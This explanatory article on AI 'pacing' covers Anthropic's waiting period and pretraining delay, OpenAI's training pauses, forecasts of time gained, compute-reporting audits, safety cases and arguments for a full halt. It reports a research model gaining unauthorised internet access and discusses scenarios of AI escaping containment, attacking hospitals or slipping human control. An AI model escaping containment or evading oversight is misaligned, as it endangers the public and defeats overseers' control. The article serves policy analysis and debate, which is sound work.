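Anthropic adopted a shorter version of the waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

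Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much larger slowdown. The group's estimates suggest that delaying one training run would have less effect than one might expect.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
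| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |
| Cap of 15% on the share of computing used to advance capabilities, from January 2027 | About a year before an "intelligence explosion", when AI research by AI makes progress extremely fast |

The six-week delay gains so little time because Anthropic's research continues during it, and the run can then start with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay and stresses that the figures for the longer waiting period are highly uncertain. Those figures also depend on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. The last estimate, from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), is also rough.

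### What the time is for

When people proposed slowing AI in 2023, Amodei saw little point, because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, and he sees more time for public debate as a further benefit. The July letter had a somewhat broader purpose. Reece (2026) quotes a passage from it about buying time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

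So far, the companies have used their delays mainly to repair their own systems. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed over 18,000 internal security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

OpenAI paused model training after the Hugging Face intrusion, and on 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. The containment problem remained, and in September a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

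OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the barriers around it. It also describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is an improvement, but it still depends on someone giving the order, and nobody gave one after the alert in June.

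Better containment at one company makes it less likely that the company's AI system will escape and attack a hospital, but it doesn't make the hospital harder to attack. It also doesn't stop criminals from using an open-weight model.

Hospitals, utilities and software maintainers would gain from slower AI progress only if they used the time to improve their defences. During a six-week delay, maintainers working at the recent pace would patch about 125 of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects. Anthropic would report nearly 900 more in that time, because holding back the next model doesn't stop existing ones from finding flaws. Even a year without new reports would let maintainers clear only about a quarter of the backlog. Paying more people to write and test patches would help maintainers more than a short delay.

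Extra time is more valuable where defenders already know what to do. Delaying AI progress by 3.5 to 5 months would not be enough for the hypothetical water companies that finished disconnecting their control systems seven months late. A year would be, provided they didn't respond to the later deadline by starting later. In that year, a hospital could set up offline backups and practise restoring its records, but it couldn't replace an old building's ventilation system or train many new doctors.

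Neither the companies' announcements nor the accord ties a delay to work of this kind. Project Glasswing came closest, because Anthropic withheld a model while outside organisations used it to repair their software. A developer could promise similar support during a future delay, such as paying open-source maintainers or giving utilities early access to test their own equipment. Without such a promise, the extra time mostly benefits whoever already has the staff to use it.

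### Whether rivals and open-weight developers would slow down

The most common objection is that a careful company or country would fall behind. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI does more of the research, more computing power means more researchers, so the United States could slow down and still speed up again later. Parrack also considers how this could go wrong, for example if American export controls fail. Amodei would combine a slowdown with tighter controls on chips, better protection of models and action against distillation.

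Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, since they would have less capable models to distil and less to steal. The size of this effect is uncertain because people disagree about how much Chinese companies depend on distillation.

The answer matters a lot for defenders. Suppose, using invented figures, that open-weight developers are six months behind the frontier and the leading companies delay a dangerous capability by 12 months.

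| How much open-weight developers slow down | Extra time before anyone can download the capability | Leading companies' head start |
|---|---|---|
| By the same 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| By 6 months | 6 months | None |
| Not at all | None | Open-weight developers have it 6 months earlier |

In the middle case, hospitals gain six months to prepare, but nobody can run a scheme like Glasswing because attackers get the capability as soon as the leading companies do. In the last case, hospitals gain nothing from the slowdown.

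Few companies want to restrict open-weight models. Four days before the pacing letter, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and others published a letter urging policymakers not to restrict them. Google and OpenAI soon joined them, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic didn't sign, but Amodei denied that it had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". This leaves a gap in the pacing proposals, because a waiting period inside an American company doesn't affect a model that people have already downloaded.

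### Better tools, incumbents and verification

A slowdown would also delay better defensive tools, and Amodei himself expects AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. The delay would be a serious drawback in areas such as vaccine design, but it matters less for software, where current models already find far more flaws than people can repair.

A cap on AI research could give defenders more access to AI in the short run. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company cuts the share of its computing used to improve capabilities from 64% to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. Those customers could include hospitals and security teams, but would also include some attackers.

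Other critics think the leading companies want to protect themselves from competition. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Trent argues that audits and reporting rules cost large companies little but would ruin small ones, and compares agreed limits on progress to a cartel. The political scientist David Karpf notes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because governments can punish banks that ignore their supervisors.

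The November essay partly answers Karpf by proposing mandatory rules and a government power to block models. The worry about small companies is strongest if the rules extend well beyond frontier developers. If they cover only the few companies with the most capable models, incumbents would bear most of the burden.

Inspectors would also have to know what a company is doing with its computers. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every kind of slowdown, including a waiting period, requires this knowledge, because a company could do forbidden research on unmonitored machines. Under this proposal, companies would regularly report how they use their computing power, and outside auditors would check the reports.

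Dean and Larsen write in the full version of their compute proposal (2026) that the basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but they think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. Even if that meant six percentage points of all a company's computing, a company that reported 15% could be using at most about 21%. That error is tolerable if the required cut is large, but it could hide a company's failure to make much of a small cut.

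Another way to set the pace is to require a company to stop until it can convince auditors, through a safety case, that a model is safe. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. It adds that auditors under commercial pressure might approve weak cases, and that stopping only when danger is close may be too late.

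### The case for a full halt

Some critics think slowing down is far from enough. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that if AI escapes human control after six more generations of models, a 14-day wait for each generation would postpone this by only 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop even if its rivals don't.

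Lifland also wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, but as a way to start negotiations with China. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as it could without China winning. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) fears that a country might stop and later have to resume from a worse position. He prefers to adjust the speed of development to how secure and resilient society is, but warns that nobody has yet settled how that would work.

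These critics mainly worry about losing control of AI, where a single failure could be final. The case for a halt is weaker if the aim is to limit misuse. A worldwide halt would stop new threats and give defenders a chance to clear their backlog, but attackers would keep the models they already have. If only the most careful companies stopped, new threats would keep coming from the others.

### What is in force in December 2026

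| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Working; voluntary |
| Evaluators' access to OpenAI | Promised by Altman in September |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Adopted as an experiment; voluntary |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Continues until at least January |
| OpenAI's pauses | Over; the new containment rules remain |
| White House accord | Signed; voluntary |
| Early government access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI | Agreed with the Trump administration |
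| 60- to 90-day wait, power to block models and industry-wide speed limit | Proposals only |

GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes an early-access agreement that lets CAISI evaluate models before public release. The agreement doesn't require the companies to delay release until defenders have acted on CAISI's findings.

Binding US limits on AI progress would require a new law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate.
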